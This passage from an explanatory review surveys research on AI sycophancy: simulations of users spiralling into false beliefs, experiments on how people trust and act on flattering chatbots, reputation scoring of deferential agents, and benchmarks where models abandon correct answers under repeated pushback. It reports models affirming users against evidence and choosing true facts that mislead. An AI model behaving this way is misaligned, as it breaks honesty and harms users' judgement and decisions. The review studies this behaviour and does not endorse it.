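| Unmodified GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The unmodified chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Contradicting the guess didn't help significantly more than confirming it, so the clearest benefit came from random data, chosen without regard to the guess. The confidence figures are less certain, since 16.1% of the random group gave no final rating, compared with 1.8% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. The puzzle was also abstract and low-stakes.

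### Spirals of false belief

In a long conversation, the agent's replies change the user's opinion, which in turn changes the next replies. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated this loop. The user starts out undecided between a true and a false answer. Each of 100 rounds then has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing each answer with a probability equal to their current belief in it.
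2. The agent privately sees two facts, each of which points to the truth 60% of the time.
3. With probability π, the agent gives the reply that best supports the stated opinion. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π and counted a spiral as "catastrophic" if the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer. When users believed the agent was impartial and the agent could invent facts, the rate rose from almost zero at π = 0 to 50% at π = 1. At π = 1 the replies only reflect the user's views, so the user tends to end up believing whichever opinion they voiced first.

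Restricting the agent to true facts reduced the spirals but didn't eliminate them, because a true fact can still support a false belief. Each fact does so 40% of the time, so the chance that at least one of two does is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. With five facts to choose from, an agent could find such a fact 92% of the time.

Chandra and colleagues then simulated users who knew the agent's strategy and had to infer π from its replies. These users spiralled far less often. Their risk was still higher than with an impartial agent when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, but it fell as π rose from 0.6 because constant agreement made the agent's sycophancy easier to detect. An agent that selected true facts was more dangerous to these users than one that invented facts, probably because selection is harder to detect.

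The paper's title makes the danger to rational users sound greater than it is. A user who starts undecided and reasons from a correct model of the agent has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood, averaged over the values of π that the user thought possible. This bound follows from general properties of Bayesian updating. The high rates occur only among users who reason perfectly but wrongly assume that the agent is impartial. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a very small increase in risk could harm many people when a billion use chatbots.

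Their estimate that π is 50% to 70% in leading models is also doubtful, because it comes from SycEval, where most changed answers went from wrong to right. Batista and Griffiths cite 14.7%, SycEval's figure for changes from right to wrong. In the simulations, however, even a π of 10% measurably raised the risk for users who trusted the agent.

Chat logs offer some evidence that the loop exists outside simulations. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) examines conversations in which 15.3% of users' messages and 28.6% of chatbots' messages endorsed delusions. A statistical model in which the user and chatbot influence each other fitted these logs much better than one that left out the chatbot's influence on the user. That supports a feedback loop, but not the claim that users update like Bayesians. The logs also contain too many delusions to show how often an ordinary user would develop one.

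### Why subordinates agree

The models so far mostly take the agent's deference as given. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, explains why workers would choose to defer even if their bosses don't enjoy flattery. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* summarises the mechanism. A boss wants a worker to investigate a question carefully but has only their own rough estimate to judge the result by, so the boss pays more for reports close to that estimate. This rewards effort, because careful work and the boss's estimate both tend to be near the truth. But it also rewards finding out what the boss thinks. With the numbers used above, an honest agent matches the manager's lean only 57% of the time, while a copier always does.

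Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to drop incentive pay, accepting less effort to get honest reports. Workers' wish to conform also tends to centralise decisions, since a boss gains less by consulting people who repeat the boss's view. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute that the firm must choose between effort and honesty, showing that an optimally designed contract can make the worker both exert effort and report truthfully. Conformity would then be caused by a poor contract rather than by subjective evaluation itself.

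A concern for reputation can have the same effect as pay, depending on the kind of question. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* contrasts its own model with one by Gentzkow and Shapiro, in which a source names one of two possible answers. When one answer is more likely from the start, a perfect source names it more often than a poor one. In the supplier example, an agent that guessed at random would agree with the manager 50% of the time and a perfect one 60%, so agreement is a weak sign of quality and an unreliable agent looks better by agreeing. When the answer is an estimate on a continuous scale, an agent that wants to look reliable has reason to exaggerate instead, unless users check surprising answers more often.

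In Prendergast's model, a boss should hide their own estimate until the worker has reported, since a worker who knows the estimate can match it without doing any research. Overcoming Bias objects that real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. It suggests that these bosses want to display dominance, or expect their own superiors to judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them.

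## How people's trust and choices respond to sycophantic advice

Most of the models so far assume that users reason by Bayes' rule. Experiments show how real people respond to sycophantic advice, but their results seem to conflict, partly because researchers measure different things. Suppose an agent endorses the office manager's plan to stay with the first supplier. The manager may report more trust in the agent, want to use it again, and become more likely to place the order. Only the order affects what the office gets, and these responses don't always occur together. A manager can enjoy an agent's replies without acting on them, or follow advice from an agent they find irritating.

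### How often models side with users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science, first compared answers from 11 models with human answers. The models included GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and several open models. The researchers calculated how often answers affirmed what the user had done or planned to do, counting only those that explicitly affirmed or rejected it.

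| Prompts | Number | Humans affirm | Models affirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | 87% |
| Reddit posts whose readers judged the poster to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal actions | 6,560 | – | 47% |

The paper's best-known result is that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This figure is a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, it covers two sets of prompts. The paper's charts show gaps of 48 points from a human baseline of 39% and 51 points from a baseline of 0%, which average about 49. A relative increase can't be calculated from a baseline of zero. On the requests for personal advice, the models affirmed users more than twice as often as people did.

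The baseline is 0% because Cheng and colleagues selected only posts with a verdict against the poster. Reddit's readers can be wrong, but the result held when the researchers used crowdworkers' judgements instead.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann, includes a broader and more recent comparison. They sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The messages covered 30 decisions, with a user leaning each way, and the researchers counted the considerations for and against the user's leaning in each first reply. On average, every model raised more considerations for the leaning than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. Newer models are much better at rejecting a false answer that a user asserts, but the considerations they raise seem to favour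 the user's leaning about as much as before.

### Conflicts with other people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the poster in one of four Reddit conflicts and read an AI reply that affirmed or disapproved of their actions. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower ratings were with the sycophantic AI, on a scale from 1 to 7.

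| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, where people know more and have more at stake, but they didn't disappear. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants with the disapproving AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with the sycophantic one. Participants wrote these letters as part of an experiment, so the evidence concerns intentions more than behaviour.

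Neither the reply's tone nor its label made a significant difference to these judgements. The reply's content may have mattered more, since sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often.

The experiments lacked a neutral AI, so they can't show how much of each gap came from affirmation and how much from disapproval. Cheng and colleagues explain that readers often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. For *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) built a neutral AI by having a second model remove validating language from the first model's replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic AI did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral AI did.

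This result suggests that part of the gap comes from the disapproving AI changing people's minds. It doesn't refute the earlier result, because blaming someone else isn't the same as believing oneself to be right. Sycophancy still does harm when the user is in the wrong, because an honest adviser would have told them so.

### Thirty decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann's main experiment asked a different question, namely whether sycophantic advice pushes people further in the direction they already lean. In March 2026, 1,510 US adults each faced ten of 30 decision tasks taken from earlier economic research. They divided money with a stranger, allocated savings, estimated a tax bill or said what they would pay for coffee. Most tasks had real payments attached. Each task had four steps:

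1. The participant read the task and said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger little or a lot.
2. The computer assigned them at random to no chat, a baseline chatbot or a more sycophantic one. GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 ran both chatbots.
3. Those with a chatbot talked to it for two and a half to four minutes, starting from a message that stated their leaning.
4. The participant made the decision.

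The baseline chatbot was sycophantic, as its 29-point preference for supporting considerations shows. If people took this at face value, those leaning up should have ended higher and those leaning down lower. The opposite happened. Measured in standard deviations of the choices people made without a chat, the chatbot lowered the choices of those leaning up by 0.113 and raised the choices of those leaning down by 0.103. The change in the gap between them is

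−0.113 − 0.103 ≈ −0.22.

Without a chat, the gap was 1.03, so the advice narrowed it by about a fifth. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks. The clearest exception was the price of coffee, where the gap widened, though chance could explain that result.

The more sycophantic chatbot was 59 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration that favoured the user's leaning than one that didn't. It narrowed the gap between people by only 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Sycophancy therefore influenced people, and enough of it cancelled the convergence that the baseline advice produced. But even this chatbot didn't push people further apart than they would have been without a chat.

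Few experts expected the advice to narrow the gap. The economists described the experiment to 249 researchers, mostly from economics, psychology and computer science. Of these, 84.7% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, but 82.3% predicted that its advice would widen the gap. Only 10% predicted a narrowing at least as large as the real one. The economists defined sycophancy before asking for predictions, which may have led the researchers to expect more harm.

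Narrowing a gap doesn't always improve decisions. Two people who send a stranger different amounts may both be acting on their own values, in which case bringing their choices closer together helps neither. Tasks with a correct answer give better evidence of benefit, and on these the baseline chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Participants also felt more confident, but that is weaker evidence, because in Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, confidence rose among people whose chatbot only confirmed their guesses.

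The benefit probably comes from the information the chatbot provides. The gap narrowed more in conversations where the chatbot raised more opposing considerations, stated more facts or mentioned a number close to the right answer. Flattery predicted the result less well than the balance of arguments did, and longer chats didn't narrow the gap more. People who used AI at least weekly also converged more than others, which is consistent with experienced users having learned to expect a slant and discount it. These patterns are correlations, and frequent users may differ from others in many ways.

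The experiment also had no impartial chatbot. Since more sycophancy weakened the narrowing, less might have strengthened it. In the tasks with correct answers, the baseline advice was better than none, but it may have been worse than impartial advice from the same model.

### What people trust

In the live chats about real conflicts, Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated the sycophantic AI's replies 0.46 points higher in quality on the seven-point scale. They also trusted its ability 0.43 points more and its integrity 0.45 points more. But when the researchers labelled the same reply as coming from an AI instead of a person, participants trusted it less, even though it changed their judgement of the conflict just as much.

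These ratings don't show whether people reward sycophancy or punish criticism. Naveed and Fain (2026) come closer to separating the two in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They tested GPT-5.4 mini with four sets of instructions: one put accuracy first, one asked for mild sycophancy, one asked for strong sycophancy, and one gave only the task. Under repeated pressure to accept a wrong answer, the model ended up right on 81.9% of questions with the accuracy-first instructions, 59.6% with only the task, and 8.7% with the strongly sycophantic instructions.

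Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, they rated the objective version lower than the ordinary one for both trust (an average of 3.73 versus 4.26) and satisfaction (3.76 versus 4.41). Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one on trust, satisfaction or respect.

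The policy discussions had no correct answers and accuracy was tested separately, so the participants didn't knowingly prefer a less accurate chatbot. They may also have disliked the objective version's tone. But they gave similar ratings to a chatbot that usually keeps a right answer under pressure and one that almost never does. Opinions changed in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. In a second experiment, 198 people got feedback on two emails they had drafted, and the final emails were of similar quality with all four versions. The emails were simple complaints to a shop and a property manager, so better feedback may not have been able to improve them much.

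In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) tested the effects of agreement and praise separately. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four GPT-4o chatbots. Two chatbots adapted to the participant's view, and two kept presenting both sides. In each pair, one gave compliments and the other stayed neutral. The table shows how authentic participants found each chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 7.

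| | Adapts to the user's view | Presents both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Gives compliments | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Stays neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement seemed more sincere without compliments than with them. When the chatbot's tone was neutral, some participants apparently took its agreement as a sign that they had argued well. The office manager might therefore be suspicious of "What an excellent choice!" but not of a dry comparison that reaches the same conclusion.

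The evidence for this pattern is fairly weak. The interaction between agreement and praise was only modestly significant (p = 0.033). Participants barely noticed the difference in praise, rating the complimentary chatbots 4.97 and the neutral ones 4.81 for warmth and similar qualities. Sun and Wang also estimated the effect on trust indirectly, through authenticity, which requires more assumptions than comparing average trust between groups. Attitudes towards self-driving cars barely changed overall.

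A smaller experiment shows that people's ratings of a chatbot don't always reflect the harm it does to their work. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to improve two faulty models. Each student used a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions for one task and one that corrected them for the other. With the sycophantic chatbot, students followed more unhelpful advice, corrected fewer misconceptions and produced worse models. Yet they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference between them.

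### Whether people come back

Willingness to return depends on what people want from the conversation. In the live chats about conflicts, Cheng and colleagues' participants rated their likelihood of returning 0.61 points higher after talking to the sycophantic AI. Conlon and Schwardmann asked people to choose between the same chatbot and a different one for a later task, and put the choice into effect for a random 1% of participants. About 65% chose the same one. The share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic chatbot, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants also rated that chatbot slightly less useful (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and slightly less enjoyable.

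Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people briefly discuss a personal situation with each of three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. These people tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than those who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

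The same researchers also ran the only one of these experiments to test repeated use, following 1,364 US adults for three weeks. Participants either had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. The conversations were about possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do harm.

By the end of the study, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than among people who used the neutral chatbot. Users of the sycophantic chatbot also felt increasingly understood by it, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70), but they spent no less time with other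 people.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot said they were more likely to act on its advice than those who used the neutral one, but they weren't significantly more certain of their views. The experiment doesn't show whether they made worse decisions. It suggests that with repeated use, people can grow more attached to a chatbot because they feel understood, even if its advice doesn't improve.

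### Trust measured by behaviour

How people use advice can reveal more than how they rate it. *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) reports an early experiment in which 100 people answered three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Participants gave a first answer to each question, then a final answer after a chance to consult a chatbot. They had to use the chatbot for the first question but could skip it for the other two. Half had ordinary ChatGPT, and half had a version instructed to agree with whatever they said.

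Of the 50 people with access to ordinary ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed it on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 with access to the sycophantic version. Reported trust rose among people with ordinary ChatGPT and fell among those with the sycophantic version, the opposite of what Cheng and colleagues found.

Even the 29 may not have trusted the chatbot, because following a chatbot that always repeats a person's first answer is the same as keeping that answer. Carro looked more closely at 16 of them who never saw the correct answers, and 15 said the chatbot wasn't reliable or accurate. The sample is also selective, because Carro excluded 70 other participants who had broken the instructions or whose sycophantic chatbot had put accuracy first.

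### Why the results clash

Most of these results are compatible once one accounts for what each experiment compared. Each row of the table describes the effect of the more sycophantic advice relative to the comparison.

| Experiment | Comparison | Trust or approval | Wish to use it again | Judgements and decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Disapproving AI | Higher | Higher | More sure of being right, less willing to make amends |
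| Conlon and Schwardmann, baseline | No chat | – | – | People with opposite leanings move closer |
| Conlon and Schwardmann, more sycophantic | Baseline chatbot | Slightly less useful | Slightly lower, perhaps by chance | People move closer by much less |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral AI | More helpful and understanding | Higher | No extra blame for others after one conversation |
| Naveed and Fain, sycophantic versions | Ordinary chatbot | No clear difference | – | No clear difference |
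| Carro | Ordinary chatbot | Lower | Lower | – |

Studies seem to disagree about how sycophantic advice affects decisions, in large part because they use different comparison groups. Suppose 100 managers lean towards one supplier. Without advice, 80 would order from it. With a sycophantic agent, 70 would, because the agent still mentions a few drawbacks, and with an agent that bluntly argues against the choice, 50 would. An experiment comparing the two agents would find that sycophancy keeps 20 managers with their first choice, while one comparing the sycophantic agent with no advice would find that the agent moves 10 away from it. Both findings would be correct. The first comparison is useful to a developer deciding how an agent should behave, and the second to a manager deciding whether to consult one.

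The type of decision probably matters too. In a tax problem, a chatbot can supply facts and calculations the user lacks, and even slanted advice may contain some of them. In a quarrel between friends, the chatbot knows only the user's side, so it has less independent information to offer, and the user has a personal stake in the verdict. Choosing a new supplier is more like the tax problem, while defending last year's choice to a colleague is more like the quarrel.

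Conlon and Schwardmann's results count against one version of this explanation. The gap narrowed about as much in moral tasks as in others, so moral content alone doesn't seem to make sycophancy harmful. But their moral tasks were mostly short games or hypothetical policies, and they acknowledge that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity or relationships are at stake.

The strength of the sycophancy helps to explain the results on trust. Carro's chatbot agreed with everything, and many participants noticed. Cheng and colleagues set their live sycophantic chatbot to affirm users about as often as commercial models do, and Stanford University reports that participants rated the sycophantic and critical AIs as equally objective. Sycophancy may raise trust while people mistake it for an honest opinion and lower trust once it becomes obvious. Naveed and Fain's results only partly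 fit this explanation, since participants rated the strongly sycophantic version about as highly as the ordinary one. Agreement may be harder to recognise as a fault in a policy discussion than in a question about a date.

These studies measured different kinds of trust. Cheng and colleagues asked about ability and integrity, Conlon and Schwardmann asked about usefulness, and Carro observed whether people used and followed the chatbot. Someone who wants comfort may return to an AI that makes them feel understood, while someone with a bonus at stake may prefer one that gets the answer right. A company that measures only approval could confuse these two preferences, which matters for ratings of agents.

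### After the advice proves wrong

A manager who follows bad advice may later discover the mistake, but most of the experiments above ended before participants could learn they had been misled. Carro's is a partial exception, because half of each group saw the correct answer after each question. Among people who used the sycophantic chatbot, reported trust fell significantly for those who saw the answers (p = 0.0016) but not for those who didn't (p = 0.26).

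The two groups differed less in their behaviour. Of the 25 people who saw the answers, 13 followed the chatbot throughout, compared with 16 of the 25 who didn't see them. A difference of three people could easily be chance, so the experiment can't show how much finding out the truth reduces reliance on a sycophantic agent.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied the effect of feedback more thoroughly, but with chatbots that argued for an assigned answer instead of the user's. Participants first answered 30 difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The chatbot argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four discussions, and the fifth measured how much participants still relied on it.

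When participants saw the correct answer after each discussion, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the accurate chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%, so participants hadn't learned to tell good advisers from bad ones by their arguments. Reliance tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes. Flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with successful persuasion, although the researchers didn't assign it at random.

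Sycophantic advice may be harder to learn from than the advice in these experiments. A manager can easily blame an agent that wrongly contradicted them if the order goes badly, but if the agent wrongly agreed, the manager made the same mistake and may excuse both. Feedback is also less clear in an office than in a quiz, because a late delivery shows that the chosen supplier performed badly but not that another would have done better. None of these experiments tests how trust changes when people learn that an agent had agreed with them against the evidence.

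### Handing over the decision

In all the experiments above on sycophantic advice, the participant made the final choice. An agent that places the order itself removes that step, and research on such delegation hasn't yet varied how sycophantic the agent is. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which people could delegate decisions to an AI in grammar, travel and image-question tasks. People who believed more strongly that the AI would be right were much more likely to delegate. This link was weakest for image questions, where people already delegated often. People with more general trust in automation also delegated more, but knowing more about AI made no reliable difference.

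If sycophancy makes an agent seem more accurate, people may hand more decisions to it. This inference combines findings from different experiments, though, and its first step is uncertain. Cheng and colleagues found higher trust only in comparison with an AI that disapproved of the user, and extra sycophancy did not increase trust in Naveed and Fain's experiment.

Many people also say that they don't want to give up the final decision. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) describes a survey of 289 US adults with experience of AI, using scenarios from nine areas of life. Those who trusted the agent more wanted more automation. When participants answered in their own words, however, they often preferred an agent that does much of the work while a person supervises it or keeps the final say. These are stated preferences about imagined agents, and people may behave differently once approving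 each step becomes tedious.

Keeping the final say protects a manager less when the agent is sycophantic. If the agent recommends a supplier because the manager already prefers it, the manager has little reason to reject the recommendation. Their approval is then not an independent check, because the same preference shaped both the recommendation and the approval.

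## What ratings of a deferential agent measure

After the paper arrives, the marketplace that supplied the agent may ask the office manager to rate the agent. Other managers will use the rating to decide whether to hire it. The rating helps them only if the first manager rated the quality of the advice and the agent will treat them as it treated the first manager.

### From ratings to a score

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a simple way to turn ratings into a score:

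score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

The formula assumes that each job independently has the same unknown chance of going well. If every chance from 0 to 1 is considered equally likely at the start, the score is the expected value of that chance given the ratings so far. A new agent starts at 0.5, one good rating raises its score to 0.67, and seven good ratings and one bad one give 0.8.

Clients can split a rating between good and bad, and a marketplace can give more weight to large transactions or to raters with good reputations. These refinements don't change what the score measures, because Jøsang and Ismail define its two inputs as the client's satisfaction and dissatisfaction. They also consider reputation subjective by nature.

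### When clients reward agreement

Suppose two agents work for managers whose initial lean is right 60% of the time (p = 0.6). Both agents judge suppliers correctly 85% of the time (q = 0.85), but one repeats the manager's lean in half of its jobs (d = 0.5). By the earlier calculation, the deferential agent agrees with managers 78.5% of the time and is right 72.5% of the time. The independent agent agrees 57% of the time and is right 85% of the time.

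If managers rate an agent well whenever it agrees with them and badly whenever it doesn't, the expected scores after 100 jobs are (78.5 + 1)/102, or 0.78, for the deferential agent and (57 + 1)/102, or 0.57, for the independent one. The deferential agent scores higher even though it gives worse advice, and collecting more ratings only makes this wrong ranking more certain.

Now suppose managers check how some orders turned out and rate those jobs on whether the agent was right.

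| Share of jobs rated on checked outcomes | Deferential agent's score | Independent agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| 25% | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 75% | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| 100% | 0.72 | 0.84 |

Deferring with probability d raises an agent's rate of agreement by 0.43d and lowers its accuracy by 0.25d. If a share v of jobs are rated on checked outcomes and the rest are rated on agreement, the independent agent is rated higher only when 0.25v > 0.43(1 − v), or v is above about 63%. Because d cancels, the threshold is the same whether an agent defers occasionally or always. It rises to 85% if managers' leanings are right 80% of the time, although deference then does less harm.

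A marketplace that can check only 10% of jobs could get the same balance by counting each checked rating about 15 or 16 times as much as an unchecked one. But the checks have to cover agreements as well as disagreements. Suppose managers investigate every disagreement, rate it on whether the agent was right, and give every agreement a good rating without checking it. The independent agent then gets 91% good ratings and the deferential one 95.5%, because only mistaken disagreements can get bad ratings and the deferential agent disagrees half as often.

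These figures are illustrative and do not estimate how real marketplaces behave. Clients also rate speed and price. Different experiments found higher, lower and unchanged user approval of the more sycophantic chatbot.

### A good record with easier clients

Even if clients check every outcome, an agent's score averages over the conditions in which it was earned. Suppose an agent judges independently for neutral clients and is right 85% of the time, but always repeats an insistent client's first guess, which is right 60% of the time. After 90 neutral clients and 10 insistent ones, its expected score is 82.5%. An insistent manager who hires the agent because of that score gets advice no better than their own first guess.

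To account for changing behaviour, Jøsang and Ismail use a forgetting factor, which shrinks the weight of all earlier ratings each time a new one arrives. ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, show how strong the effect can be. With a factor of 0.5, five good ratings followed by a bad one give a score just under 0.5, compared with 0.75 without forgetting. With a factor of 0.9, all the ratings together never carry more weight than ten new ones. Forgetting helps when an agent gets worse over time, but if its conduct changes from client to client, the score just reflects the most recent clients.

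Real models behave very differently under pressure. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who believes something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors. The simulated user asked a question that assumed the false belief, then raised a new objection each turn for up to 24 more turns. They counted a collapse only when the tested model asserted the falsehood as an unconditional fact. The table shows how many of 100 questions each model got right at first and still hadn't collapsed on later.

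| Model | First answer | After 4 objections | After 9 | After 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98 | 75 | 55 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 | 58 | 38 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94 | 49 | 7 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92 | 50 | 24 | 8 |

GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro differ by 4 points on the first answer and by 32 after 24 objections, so a track record based on clients who ask only once would barely separate them. In models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the correct position still appeared in the reasoning in 50% to 89% of the analysed cases where the model abandoned it, so the decline isn't mainly due to lost knowledge.

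Few clients would object 24 times, and the models had no documents to consult. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, although a human who labelled 100 of the replies agreed with its verdict on 88% of them. When the question assumed a stereotype instead of a false fact, the models gave way less often, with collapse rates of 20% to 62% by the last turn.

Deference depends on how a client presses a claim as well as on how long. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, put about 42,000 factual questions to 14 open models and varied how the user presented a wrong answer. Attributing the answer to an unnamed expert lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points. The largest drop, 29 points, came from the wording "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" This drop probably overstates deference, because X is the literal answer to that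 question.

Users who said they were unsure had the least influence. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* found the opposite for leading questions about personal decisions, with more agreement after "maybe?" than after "right?". The effect of a client's manner therefore seems to depend on the task and the wording too. The user's claimed expertise made almost no difference in the factual test. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) similarly reports differences of at most 4.4% between users who called themselves beginners and those who called themselves advanced.

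A long-standing client may also get different treatment from a new one. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that giving a model a user's past conversations or stored profile generally increased its agreement with that user, though the effect varied by model. Past conversations raised Llama 4 Scout's agreement by 25%, while a stored profile made no significant difference for that model. Neither significantly affected GPT 5.1.

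Behaviour is much more predictable when the pressure stays the same. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) sent 60 models scripted scenes in which a user pushes for four turns, for example to get a letter signed in a former manager's name or approval for an unaffordable lease. In the first set of scenes, models gave way 22% of the time. When a model went through the same scene twice, both runs ended the same way 90% of the time. If each run had independently had a 22% chance of giving way, two runs would have matched only about 66% of the time. An agent's past conduct can therefore predict its future conduct when the record comes from similar situations.

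Parikh also found that newer models gave way less often. If an operator has since upgraded an agent's model, the agent's old record may therefore understate how well it behaves now. A record from neutral clients may also overstate how well the agent behaves with insistent ones.

### Whether an agent can have a reputation at all

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, make the stronger claim that reputation cannot work for current language-model agents. They point out that reputation both gives future clients information and punishes bad conduct through lost work. They derive eight preconditions for reputation to work from research in biology, game theory and economics. The rated party must persist, behave consistently, deal with others repeatedly and remember what happened. Punishment must hurt it, and a new identity must be difficult or expensive to obtain. Others must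 be able to observe its conduct and learn from what happens to it.

They argue that four features of agents undermine these conditions:

- An agent is an assembly of a model, instructions, tools and memory. Its operator can replace any part while the name and the ratings stay the same.
- Its character depends on its instructions and can drift during a conversation.
- Using the model doesn't change its weights, and its operator can erase or edit its external memory, so a punishment may leave no lasting lesson.
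- Copies cost almost nothing. A disgraced agent can return under a new name, and someone can clone a trusted one and alter the copy.

They compare rating such an agent to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, whose one name can cover several discontinuous selves. Courts have never settled who is responsible in such cases, and agents lack even the single body those selves share.

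The argument is conceptual, and parts of it are too strong. It includes the claim that the Beta system assumes behaviour is fixed "invariantly in time", but that phrase comes from ElSalamouny and colleagues' description of the basic model. Jøsang and Ismail added forgetting because behaviour may change. Parikh's repeated runs were also more consistent than the argument implies, at least for a fixed model in a fixed situation.

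A more important question is whether the agent itself has to satisfy all eight conditions. Reviews of office printers are useful even though a printer can't respond to them. Hu and colleagues answer that manufacturers are liable for defects and their products stay the same after sale, while an agent can change without notice and may have no responsible owner. But an agent's operator can keep it stable and accept responsibility for it.

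An operator can keep the product stable by pinning a version, which means fixing the model, instructions and tools and starting a new record whenever any of them changes. Hu and colleagues propose a strict version, called configuration binding, which would tie an agent's identity cryptographically to its parts. Any change would trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion, since resetting a reputation makes sense only if it was informative before the change.

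They acknowledge that it is hard to decide how small a change should reset an agent's record. If new memories reset it, an agent that remembers its clients would lose its record after every job. If they don't, the same record would cover the agent before and after it learned what a client likes to hear. Pinning also doesn't solve the problem of insistent clients, since the models in SPINE stayed the same from the first question to the last objection while the conversation changed.

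A marketplace can hold an operator responsible for its agents by showing them to fewer clients, withholding payment or excluding the operator. Hu and colleagues accept that this works for today's commercial services, whose operators are identifiable, but they expect it to fail in two stages. First, as agents delegate to other agents, the person who takes the blame may have had little understanding of what happened or control over it. Eventually, some agents may have no responsible person behind them, such as abandoned agents that keep running or agents created by other agents. Hu and colleagues think the web is moving in this direction, and they give examples but don't measure how common such agents are.

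They also reply to several other objections:

- Companies have reputations without having bodies. Hu and colleagues answer that corporate reputation works because shareholders can lose money, executives can face prosecution and employees can lose their jobs. This reply also supports punishing operators, since the people behind an agent can suffer in the same ways.
- Models are becoming safer and more stable. They reply that good behaviour belongs to a particular configuration, so it may not survive a change of parts.
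- Future agents may learn continually from experience. They reply that this would give agents a lasting memory but make their behaviour less stable.
- Human identity is fluid too. They reply that nobody can copy a person at no cost, reset them to an earlier state or silently replace them under the same name.

Some evidence suggests that models don't respond to the prospect of a rating. In one prompt, Seo and colleagues told the model, "I will be evaluating your response." Accuracy differed by at most 2 points from that with a prompt in which the user claimed always to trust AI. A sentence in a prompt is a weak threat, but the result fits Hu and colleagues' view that agents don't fear for their reputations the way people do.

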